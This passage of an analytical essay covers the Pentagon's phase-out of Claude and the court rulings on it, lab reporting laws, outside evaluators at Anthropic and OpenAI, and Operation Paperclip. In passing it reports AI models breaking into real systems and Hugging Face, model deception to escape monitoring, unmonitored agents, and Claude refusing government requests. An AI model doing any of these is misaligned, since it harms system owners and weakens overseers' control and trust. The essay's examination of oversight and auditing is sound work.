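The Pentagon has not published any exemptions or said how many units asked for one or how many it granted. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo from Davies, dated 2 April, which shows that the Pentagon did move the deadline.

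| Who set the date | When | Deadline for removing Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth, on social media | 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies, first memo | 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies, second memo | 2 April | 29 September |

The two memos are almost identical, but in the second Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A week before the second memo, the California court had temporarily blocked Hegseth's order and one of the two designations, which may explain why she issued a new, softer version. She also restarted the 180 days from the new date, so every unit got almost four more weeks without having to apply for an exemption.

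Use of Claude in September was late by Hegseth's original date but permitted under the second memo, which extended the deadline. The use that the BBC's sources described was probably after 29 September, so it would have needed either an exemption or another extension. The available evidence suggests that the migration overran. Michael had spoken of finishing a migration and did not mention any work that would stay on Claude with permission. He also praised the replacements, which would make it awkward for his department to certify that no viable alternative existed. The BBC found no explanation for the delay. The Pentagon may have granted unpublished exemptions, particularly for classified work, and these might have lapsed when the replacements were ready.

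The use of Mythos, Anthropic's flaw-finding model, is harder to explain as slow removal, because a phase-out period does not obviously cover new use of a banned supplier's product. The Northern District of California cites press reports from around mid-April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used it throughout the dispute. An exemption would have been easier to justify for Mythos than for a model that summarises documents, because few alternatives could do its work. The Pentagon has not announced such an exemption.

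### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. It won in one and lost in the other.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California struck down the designation under the older law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that Congress had meant covert attacks, and that a supplier who openly and stubbornly insists on contract terms is not an adversary for doing so. Hegseth had also not given milder measures the consideration the law requires. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

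Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government argued that it would have done the same over the contract terms alone. She replied that it had accepted the two limits for two years without losing trust in the company. She pointed to Michael's memo, in which he cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to consider the company a greater risk. She also concluded from the threat to use the Defense Production Act and the continuing talks about Mythos that officials did not really expect sabotage. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

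The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend this designation while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

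The D.C. Circuit upheld the ban by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, that this manipulates how the product works, and that the company's motives do not matter. RedState quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions".

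The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a defence system might "fail to engage" because of this training, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved those problems. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Claude had refused requests because the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

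Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the majority was making contractors choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking being labelled a national security threat.

Her objection matters beyond this contract, because the majority's reading counts training a model to refuse dangerous requests as manipulating the product. Almost every commercial model could meet that part of the definition, so much would depend on which suppliers the secretary chose to pursue. He must still find that the risk is significant and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority accepted little evidence for either finding. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes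 may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The ban on using Claude in defence work stands until a court or the Pentagon changes the second designation.

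### What each side could do without

The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic. The designation could cost the company far more by driving away contractors and other customers. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Amodei knew of the threatened designation when he turned the Pentagon down.

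On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also dropped its promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards, citing competition. Dropping that promise while keeping its two limits for the Pentagon makes more sense if the company could bear losing revenue but not falling behind its competitors. Keeping the limits did not slow its research and had some commercial benefit, as more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the ban. Anthropic had conceded nearly everything else the Pentagon asked for, so it was defending only the limits it considered essential.

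The Pentagon had a stronger claim of necessity than a company with a product to launch, because it was at war and its analysts were using Claude every day. Removing Claude abruptly could have endangered the soldiers the ban was supposed to protect, so continuing to use it while replacing it was not in itself hypocritical. But six months of further use is hard to reconcile with the fear that Anthropic might sabotage a battle. It fits better with the milder concern that a future version might refuse an order.

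The Pentagon eventually tested whether it could manage without Claude, which few organisations do with something they depend on. By its own account it could, after more than seven months. Claude had been indispensable largely because it took time to certify a replacement, rebuild the workflows and retrain the users. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. If a second model had already been working on the Pentagon's classified networks in February, few units could have claimed to have no viable alternative to Claude.

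## What outside evaluators can see inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Nobody outside the Pentagon could check whether the units still using Claude in October had an exemption or were late. Exceptions inside a frontier lab are even harder to see, because the lab usually wrote the rule itself and may use a model for weeks before the public knows it exists. An outsider would have to learn of an exception from a legally required report, an evaluator inside the company, or an employee willing to talk.

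### What the law makes a lab report

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight. The developer must also review whether its safeguards are adequate before it uses a model extensively inside the company, and send summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act has substantially identical text and that neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework. A developer must follow its framework, but can write one with few demanding commitments.

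The California law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to escape monitoring. If a manager lets one team skip a safeguard for a month and nothing goes wrong, there is no such incident to report, so this duty mostly covers exceptions that end badly. The regular summaries are not much better for finding exceptions. A 30-day waiver that starts the day after one summary will have ended two months before the next, and the law does not require developers to list waivers.

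Developers may cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must say what kind of information they cut and why, and keep the uncut version for five years. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the public will get a yearly overview of the incidents, without company names.

Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act does not specify whether it covers internal use, but the code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself. As Delaney and colleagues explain, signatories must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The requirement to report use comes closer to what a regulator would need to check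 a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait, but a general description of use need not include dates.

SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. The recipients do not include outside evaluators, so SB 53 would not protect a researcher who told METR about a waiver. The European code likewise concerns workers who take information to the authorities.

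According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode says that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote for legal purposes has no binding provisions on internal deployment. This is a more basic complaint than the one he made about OpenAI in February, when he disputed its reading of its own framework. Amodei defended Anthropic's framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic has little need to make exceptions for its own researchers under that framework, because it sets no firm rule on internal deployment.

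The state can still act, though. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Incidents are easier for a prosecutor to count than permissions because they leave victims and damaged systems behind.

### What a useful report would contain

Whenever a lab begins to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, Delaney and colleagues want it to write a risk report making the case that this use is safe. This would shorten the time outsiders know nothing about the model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. Delaney and colleagues also count it as internal use when staff run a released model with fewer filters than the public gets.

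The report covers two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each threat, the lab gives evidence on means, motive and opportunity. The evidence on a model's opportunity includes what the lab uses the model for, what permissions it has and how well the monitoring works. For employees, the lab would report its vetting, its record of security violations and the number of people at each level of access.

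Those numbers could reveal an unannounced exception. If a lab reports that 40 people can use its best model without filters, and three months later reports 400, somebody has loosened a rule or stopped applying it, and a regulator would know what to ask. Delaney and colleagues recommend sending the material on employees to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could use it as a guide. That is a good reason, but the public would not see some of the figures that are most useful for spotting exceptions.

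The paper's summary list of indicators has no entry for waivers, and a waiver would not appear among the security violations because someone approved it. A lab could fill the gap with a short table listing every departure from its framework, who allowed it, why, and when it ends. It would probably do so only if a regulator insisted, since many of the paper's proposals already go beyond the legal minimum.

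### What the labs agreed to show

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to Anthropic. Part of their job would be to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (pledge quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access too.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages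 its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. The table compares the METR arrangement with the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are best known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
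| People and time | Six people, on an ongoing basis | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models work against their developers | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Most internal systems that risk staff use | Models, data and periods agreed in advance | A handful of models, selected tests and documents |
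| Talking to staff | Open, with the company's encouragement | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Redaction of confidential evidence, but not of findings because they are unfavourable | Redaction, and no results on internal-only models |

METR also has a much smaller agreement with OpenAI. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. It will also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two sides agree on what the assessment will cover. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

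All four projects may find something important about the models. But for detecting exceptions, the scope of an evaluation matters more than the depth of access, and thezvi points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's own principles for outside reviews, published in September, include checking whether a team actually followed the conditions of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a risky activity is safe enough (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The closest check in OpenAI's current plans is a longer Transluce assessment early in 2027, which should include information on how test results affect release decisions.

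Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read its internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

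The missing messages are a serious gap, because a reinterpretation would not show up in model checkpoints or training data, and a chat between colleagues may be the only record of it.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Readers may therefore learn something about where OpenAI does not want people to look. OpenAI can also delay publication to allow time for fixes, which is reasonable for a security flaw but less so for a broken promise.

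### METR's review of a report it could not check

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own risks under much tighter terms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from "very low" in its February report. The argument includes the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if the first two claims were wrong.

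In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) asked whether that conclusion was right for the models Anthropic had in July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had engaged them before it offered METR employee-like access. It could have blocked publication or cut any part of the text but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after seeing its comments. This is to Anthropic's credit, but readers would not have seen the review if Anthropic had blocked it.

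The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

A conclusion that rests on models' limited ability gets weaker as models improve. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had trained better models than the ones the review covered.

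The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had cut from the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report had no way of knowing this, but the reviewers could correct their impression without revealing the examples. This may be the most useful thing an evaluator with confidential access can do. METR did much the same in November with Anthropic's public claim about the speed of its research.

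METR's newer terms also allow it to tell readers whether its conclusions depend on material that Anthropic removed, and in its November study of research speed they did. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the missing material includes METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. The public knows that material is missing, but still has to rely on METR's description of it.

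### Six people and 481 million transcripts

Good access does not help much if nobody has time to use it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had two days at first and six in the end. They had so much material to get through that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which in their own words had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

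Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its own records. In July it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, it found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might have missed it for longer if it had not been preparing files for METR.

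The August risk report disclosed other lapses that nobody had intended as exceptions. One of Anthropic's misuse classifiers had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Unrestricted agents also had access to sensitive resources without any monitoring, according to the contents list in thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*. If a company can overlook a gap in its own classifier for most of a year, six visitors could easily overlook a waiver that covers one team for a month. They would be much more likely to find it if the lab kept a register of waivers.

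### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend heavily on employees who can tell them which of several million files to open. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

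The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

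The accounts are at least partly compatible. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something the evaluator ought to know, and a company with valuable secrets is entitled to such rules. But if even the person whose job was to deal with METR could lose that job over how he did it, colleagues without such a role have good reason to say less. Even those who doubt his version may be cautious if they are unsure what they are allowed to share.

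The terms OpenAI agreed in November add to this uncertainty. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore could not report a manager's exception without OpenAI knowing that he was talking to Apollo. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it works badly for exceptions that nobody wrote down.

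Balesni recalls that in his last week he watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why they were still having these conversations after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi reports that David Robinson, the lead writer of Astra's safety report, resigned around the same time and argued that the labs' culture needed as much attention as their rules. No one has measured whether OpenAI's remaining staff have become more reluctant to talk, and any who have become more reluctant would be unlikely to say so.

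The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR had asked developers for private interviews with staff. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak freely, which is a better start than an approved list, but employees may still wonder what would happen if they did.

### How much assurance this gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of AI labs state how much certainty their work provides, as financial auditors do, using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

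At level 1, which the paper describes as the best existing practice when it was written, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. Level 2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the whole company. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

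OpenAI's four pilots probably belong at level 1. Transluce and Apollo have unusually good access, since they can use unreleased models and read the models' reasoning, but OpenAI decides which systems each assessor may examine. METR's October review of Anthropic also fits level 1, because it relied on a single document that Anthropic had written.

METR's new arrangement at Anthropic comes close to level 2 in access but may fall short in breadth. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms, while METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* concentrates on alignment, control and the speed of AI research. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, has narrower access and needs the company's approval to publish.

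The scale also includes independence. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though labs give it access and free use of their models. SE Gyges argues that this is not enough, because METR shares a research centre with some lab employees and has close social ties to others, and such ties might disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiners, Anthropic can presumably end its agreement, since no law required it to make one. METR's criticism of the August report suggests that its ties have not made it timid so far.

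Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, propose a public-interest body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees company accounts in the United States. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a lab. An audit's findings should lapse when the facts behind them change. This rule would work well for exceptions, because a lab that granted a large waiver after an audit could no longer cite the result.

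### Which exceptions would come to light

The likely results differ across the six forms of exception the invented lab could use. The table assumes the lab does not deliberately hide anything, which no arrangement at level 1 or 2 can guarantee.

| Exception | California's reporting rules | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver for one team for 30 days | Miss it, unless serious harm follows | Would probably catch it if someone wrote it down | Would catch it only if it affected the models or runs they study |
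| Standing exemption for internal research | Show it, if the published framework is clear | Would see it and how much work it covers | Could read the rule but not measure its use |
| Reinterpretation of a rule | Miss it | Have a fair chance, through documents and staff | Would probably miss it |
| Rule change | Show it, if it affects the legal framework | Would see it and perhaps the reasons | Would see only the published change |
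| Improper access for a customer | Miss it | Might miss it, because customer data is off limits | Would miss it |
| Missed deadline | Show it only if the deadline was public | Would probably catch it | Would catch it only within the agreed subject |

Rule changes are the easiest to see, because SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. This duty does not cover voluntary policies, although Anthropic and OpenAI have published changes to theirs.

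At Anthropic, METR may be least able to see what customers do. It can study how Anthropic decides who gets Mythos, but without customer data it could hardly check whether an approved customer was doing the work it had described. METR is better placed to check the 14-day wait, because the relevant records concern Anthropic's own staff and computers. Amodei's pledge gives METR that task in principle, and METR could report a breach without asking permission.

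At OpenAI, an assessor might come across an exception by accident. For example, Transluce might notice that staff had started using an unreleased model before its alignment tests were finished. Transluce could not publish results about that model, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The public would learn of the exception only if the committee or OpenAI chose to disclose it.

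## Operation Paperclip: hiring scientists the rules excluded

A written record of exceptions helps outsiders only if the people who keep it tell the truth. After the Second World War, the US military hired German weapons scientists under a rule that excluded committed Nazis, and officers running the programme changed the security reports on some of the men they wanted to hire. Much of the paperwork is now public, so historians can see how the officers did it.

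### The rule of September 1946

Recruitment began in July 1945 as Project Overcast. According to *Covert Legions*, the Army's official history of its intelligence work in occupied Germany (Boghardt, 2022), the War Department planned to bring up to 350 scientists and engineers to the United States on short-term visas to help in the war against Japan. Japan surrendered the following month, but the recruiting went on. The Army signed fewer than 200 people, partly because the contracts were short and the recruits' families had to wait in Bavaria.

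In March 1946 the department folded Overcast into a larger programme that could hire up to 1,000 people on long-term contracts and let them bring their families. Its name, Paperclip, came from the clips that officers attached to the folders of scientists they wanted. President Truman approved the policy on 3 September 1946, according to Nuremberg.media's *Harry Truman Approves Operation Paperclip* (2021). The policy excluded anyone who had taken more than a nominal part in the Nazi Party's activities or had actively supported Nazi militarism. Party membership alone did not disqualify a scientist, so somebody had to judge how committed each one had been, which became a question in the files of whether he was an "ardent Nazi".

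Through Paperclip, the military wanted to use the scientists' knowledge and keep it from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. 475 scientists had arrived by early 1948. About 1,500 came between 1945 and 1962, and nine in ten stayed for good, according to historian Brian Crim's essay *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex*, published by Library of Social Science.

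### From nomination to visa

Hunt's *Secret Agenda* (1991), a critical history by a former CNN reporter, explains that the armed services proposed the scientists and wanted many of them. One major who recruited rocket specialists for the Army's weapons department wanted 350 for his organisation alone.

Army intelligence staff in Germany then found the candidate, interviewed him and looked into his past. The Counter Intelligence Corps (CIC) did many of these checks, and its agents could be blunt because they had no laboratories to staff. Second Lieutenant Walter Jessel, a German Jew who had left Germany in 1933, screened Wernher von Braun's rocket team in June 1945. He found von Braun deceptive and warned against bringing him to America. Crim quotes Jessel describing the team as "unrepentant Nazis aware of their bargaining power with the Americans".

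The findings went to the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA) in Washington, which ran Paperclip for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The JIOA supervised the screening and compiled a dossier on each scientist. It had one member each from Army intelligence, Navy intelligence, air intelligence and the State Department, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)*. Its working staff were military intelligence officers. If the JIOA was satisfied, its director could issue a security certificate.

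The State Department was the last to review a scientist, when he needed a visa to settle in America. By then he might already have been working there for a year or more. The Army had flown von Braun to Delaware in September 1945 without the normal visa application or the usual screening of former Nazis. This mattered little at first, because he was supposed to be a temporary visitor. The historian Michael Neufeld explains in *Wernher von Braun and the Nazis* that once the Cold War had turned Paperclip into permanent immigration, the dubious records of some scientists had to be covered up. If the State Department had refused a visa at that stage, the Army would also have lost someone it had come to rely on.

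When a report was unfavourable, the JIOA could either change it or admit the problem and argue that the man was worth hiring anyway. Hunt describes a certificate for the rocket engineer Kurt Debus which concluded that his value to the Army outweighed an example of ardent Nazism.

### One word in Arthur Rudolph's file

Arthur Rudolph, one of von Braun's closest associates, worked at the rocket centre at Peenemünde, where the SS set up a camp on his recommendation. He later managed production at the Mittelwerk, an underground factory near Nordhausen where prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp built V-2 missiles. Thousands of prisoners died in the V-2 programme.

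The first American assessment of Rudolph, which Boghardt quotes, called him "100% Nazi, dangerous type, security threat" and suggested interning him. The Army offered him and the rest of the team contracts anyway. According to the Press Herald, Rudolph told investigators in 1947 that he had attended a hanging of prisoners during the war.

The American military government in Germany also reviewed his background and classified him as "an ardent Nazi". The JIOA reversed this by inserting "not" before "an". Boghardt does not date the insertion, but Hunt dates the JIOA's changes to scientists' records to 1948.

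The insertion left Truman's rule unchanged but altered the facts officials applied it to. For a waiver, someone would have had to write that Rudolph was an ardent Nazi and that the Army wanted him anyway, as the JIOA nearly did for Debus. The State Department could have disputed such a document, but it had much less reason to dispute a file that no longer showed the problem.

Calling Rudolph "not an ardent Nazi", even honestly, would have been a poor answer to what he had done, because the phrase describes a man's beliefs and the worst evidence against the rocket engineers concerned how they had treated prisoners. Neufeld thinks von Braun, for example, took little interest in Nazi ideology, but von Braun joined the party in 1937 and became an SS officer in 1940. He also visited the Mittelwerk a dozen times and discussed the transfer of skilled prisoners with the commandant of Buchenwald.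 His case is harder to follow than Rudolph's because the National Archives never received his JIOA dossier.

### The suspect who kept the evidence

Georg Rickhey had been an official at the Mittelwerk. An early American assessment described him as a strong Nazi who had reportedly instigated the hanging of twelve foreign labourers. He nevertheless came to the United States in 1946 and worked at Wright Field, an air base in Ohio.

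The Army had also shipped the factory's management papers to Wright Field. According to Hunt, an officer named Putt gave Rickhey charge of them, and all but a handful disappeared. She thinks the papers might have included sabotage reports signed by Rickhey, Rudolph or other managers. Such reports had led the SS to hang hundreds of prisoners.

Public pressure forced the Army to send Rickhey back to Germany in 1947, where a US military court tried him for war crimes and acquitted him for lack of evidence. Nobody has shown that he destroyed the papers or that they would have convicted him. But his employer had given him the opportunity and a strong motive to destroy them, which made his acquittal less convincing.

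### Why the military said it needed them

Hugh Knerr, an air force general, argued for hiring the scientists in a memo at about the time Jessel was preparing to interview them. He wrote that "pride and face-saving have no place in national insurance". German laboratories had shown that the United States was "alarmingly backward in many fields of research", he argued, and it would stay years behind unless it used German equipment and brains.

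The best evidence for this view came later, when von Braun's team built the missile that launched the first Western satellite in 1958 and the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon in 1969. Other recruits were easier to do without. In March 1951 the head of the Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine wrote that the first group had included scientists of real value, but that the school had got rid of many of the "weaker and less gifted ones". He found the second group less competent and expected to do the same with them. The letter appears in the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists* (1995), a staff memo for a government inquiry.

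Leslie Groves, who had directed the atomic bomb project, wanted foreign scientists kept away from it. He was worried about secrecy rather than Nazism, and in November 1946 he wrote that he had no objection to carefully screened physicists who would become citizens and work on other things.

The military's second argument was that rivals would get any scientist it turned down. The danger was real. The CIC found that the Soviet liaison mission, based in the US Army's headquarters building in Frankfurt, was secretly recruiting scientists from the American zone. It offered one jet engineer a three-year contract with good food, pay and housing. Army intelligence also received many reports that the Soviets were arresting scientists in their own zone and shipping them east. France was poaching scientists too. The Germans understood that this competition gave them leverage, and Jessel noticed that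 the rocket men warned of a coming war with Russia while toying with the idea of working for the Russians.

The Joint Chiefs' selection criteria included keeping a scientist from a "foreign power", and the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency's *Roster of Specialists Brought to the United States under the Paperclip Program* (1951) still described the programme's purpose as "employment and denial". This broadened the usual test of necessity, because it was enough that Moscow might want a scientist's work, even if the United States did not need it.

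American officials could also keep a scientist from the Soviets without hiring him. In 1947 the JIOA asked about Karl Krejci-Graf, an Austrian and one of Europe's leading experts on shale oil. Army intelligence replied that he was an ardent Nazi and former SS captain, barred him from leaving the small Bavarian town where he lived, and advised against letting him into the United States. He stayed in Europe. In 1949 the JIOA itself suggested using "physical restraint" to keep key scientists in the western zones.

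Confinement had drawbacks. Many scientists had slipped out of poorly guarded camps in 1945, and holding people for years without a conviction is hard to defend. For the few people who could build a long-range missile, a good job in America was probably the surest way to keep them from the Soviets. The argument is weaker for specialists the Air Force soon decided it did not need.

Being called indispensable had helped von Braun before. When the Gestapo arrested him in March 1944, his military superior and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, got him released by testifying that he was essential to the V-2 programme.

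### The objections in Washington

The rule excluding Nazis was partly the State Department's own. Dean Acheson, its second most senior official, sent Truman the policy for approval on 30 August 1946. The department had the power to refuse visas, and when the JIOA asked for them, State Department officials objected to certain scientists because of their records.

In July 1947 Bosquet Wev, the navy captain who directed the JIOA, complained to the Army's head of intelligence that the department was "beating a dead Nazi horse". He repeated the phrase in a letter to the department in March 1948, arguing that Nazism should no longer be a serious security consideration when communism was a far greater threat. The following month he told the Pentagon that most of the scientists had belonged to Nazi organisations, but that with very few exceptions circumstances had forced them to join. He warned that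 if the delays continued, some of them might fall into Russian hands.

Wev had a point about membership, since the rule allowed for people who had joined in name only. But the rule also excluded people for what they had done under the Nazis, whether or not they were still dangerous. The Soviet threat was not evidence that a particular scientist met the existing standard. It could be a good reason to change the rule, and Wev could have asked the president to do so openly.

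In September 1948 Wev signed a security certificate for Hubertus Strughold, who had directed the German air force's institute of aviation medicine. An April 1947 intelligence report had inferred from Strughold's successful career under Hitler that he must be "in full accord with Nazism", but his colleagues called him indifferent to politics or opposed to the Nazis. Wev, who weighed this evidence, had spent the spring pressing for faster approvals.

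The JIOA also resisted outside checks, or was at least slow to allow them. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, wanted the scientists' names to check against the bureau's security files. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *German Specialists and Scientists in the United States Under the Protective Custody*, the Justice Department did not agree with him until 3 December 1947, more than two years after the first scientists arrived.

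The programme was public by then. The War Department had announced it in November 1946, and forty prominent people, including Albert Einstein, wrote to Truman to express "profound concern". When a scientists' organisation made similar criticisms, Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, replied that the Russians had taken many German scientists too. The public could debate whether to employ former Nazis, but without knowing that officers were rewriting reports about them.

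### Thirty-five years before the files came out

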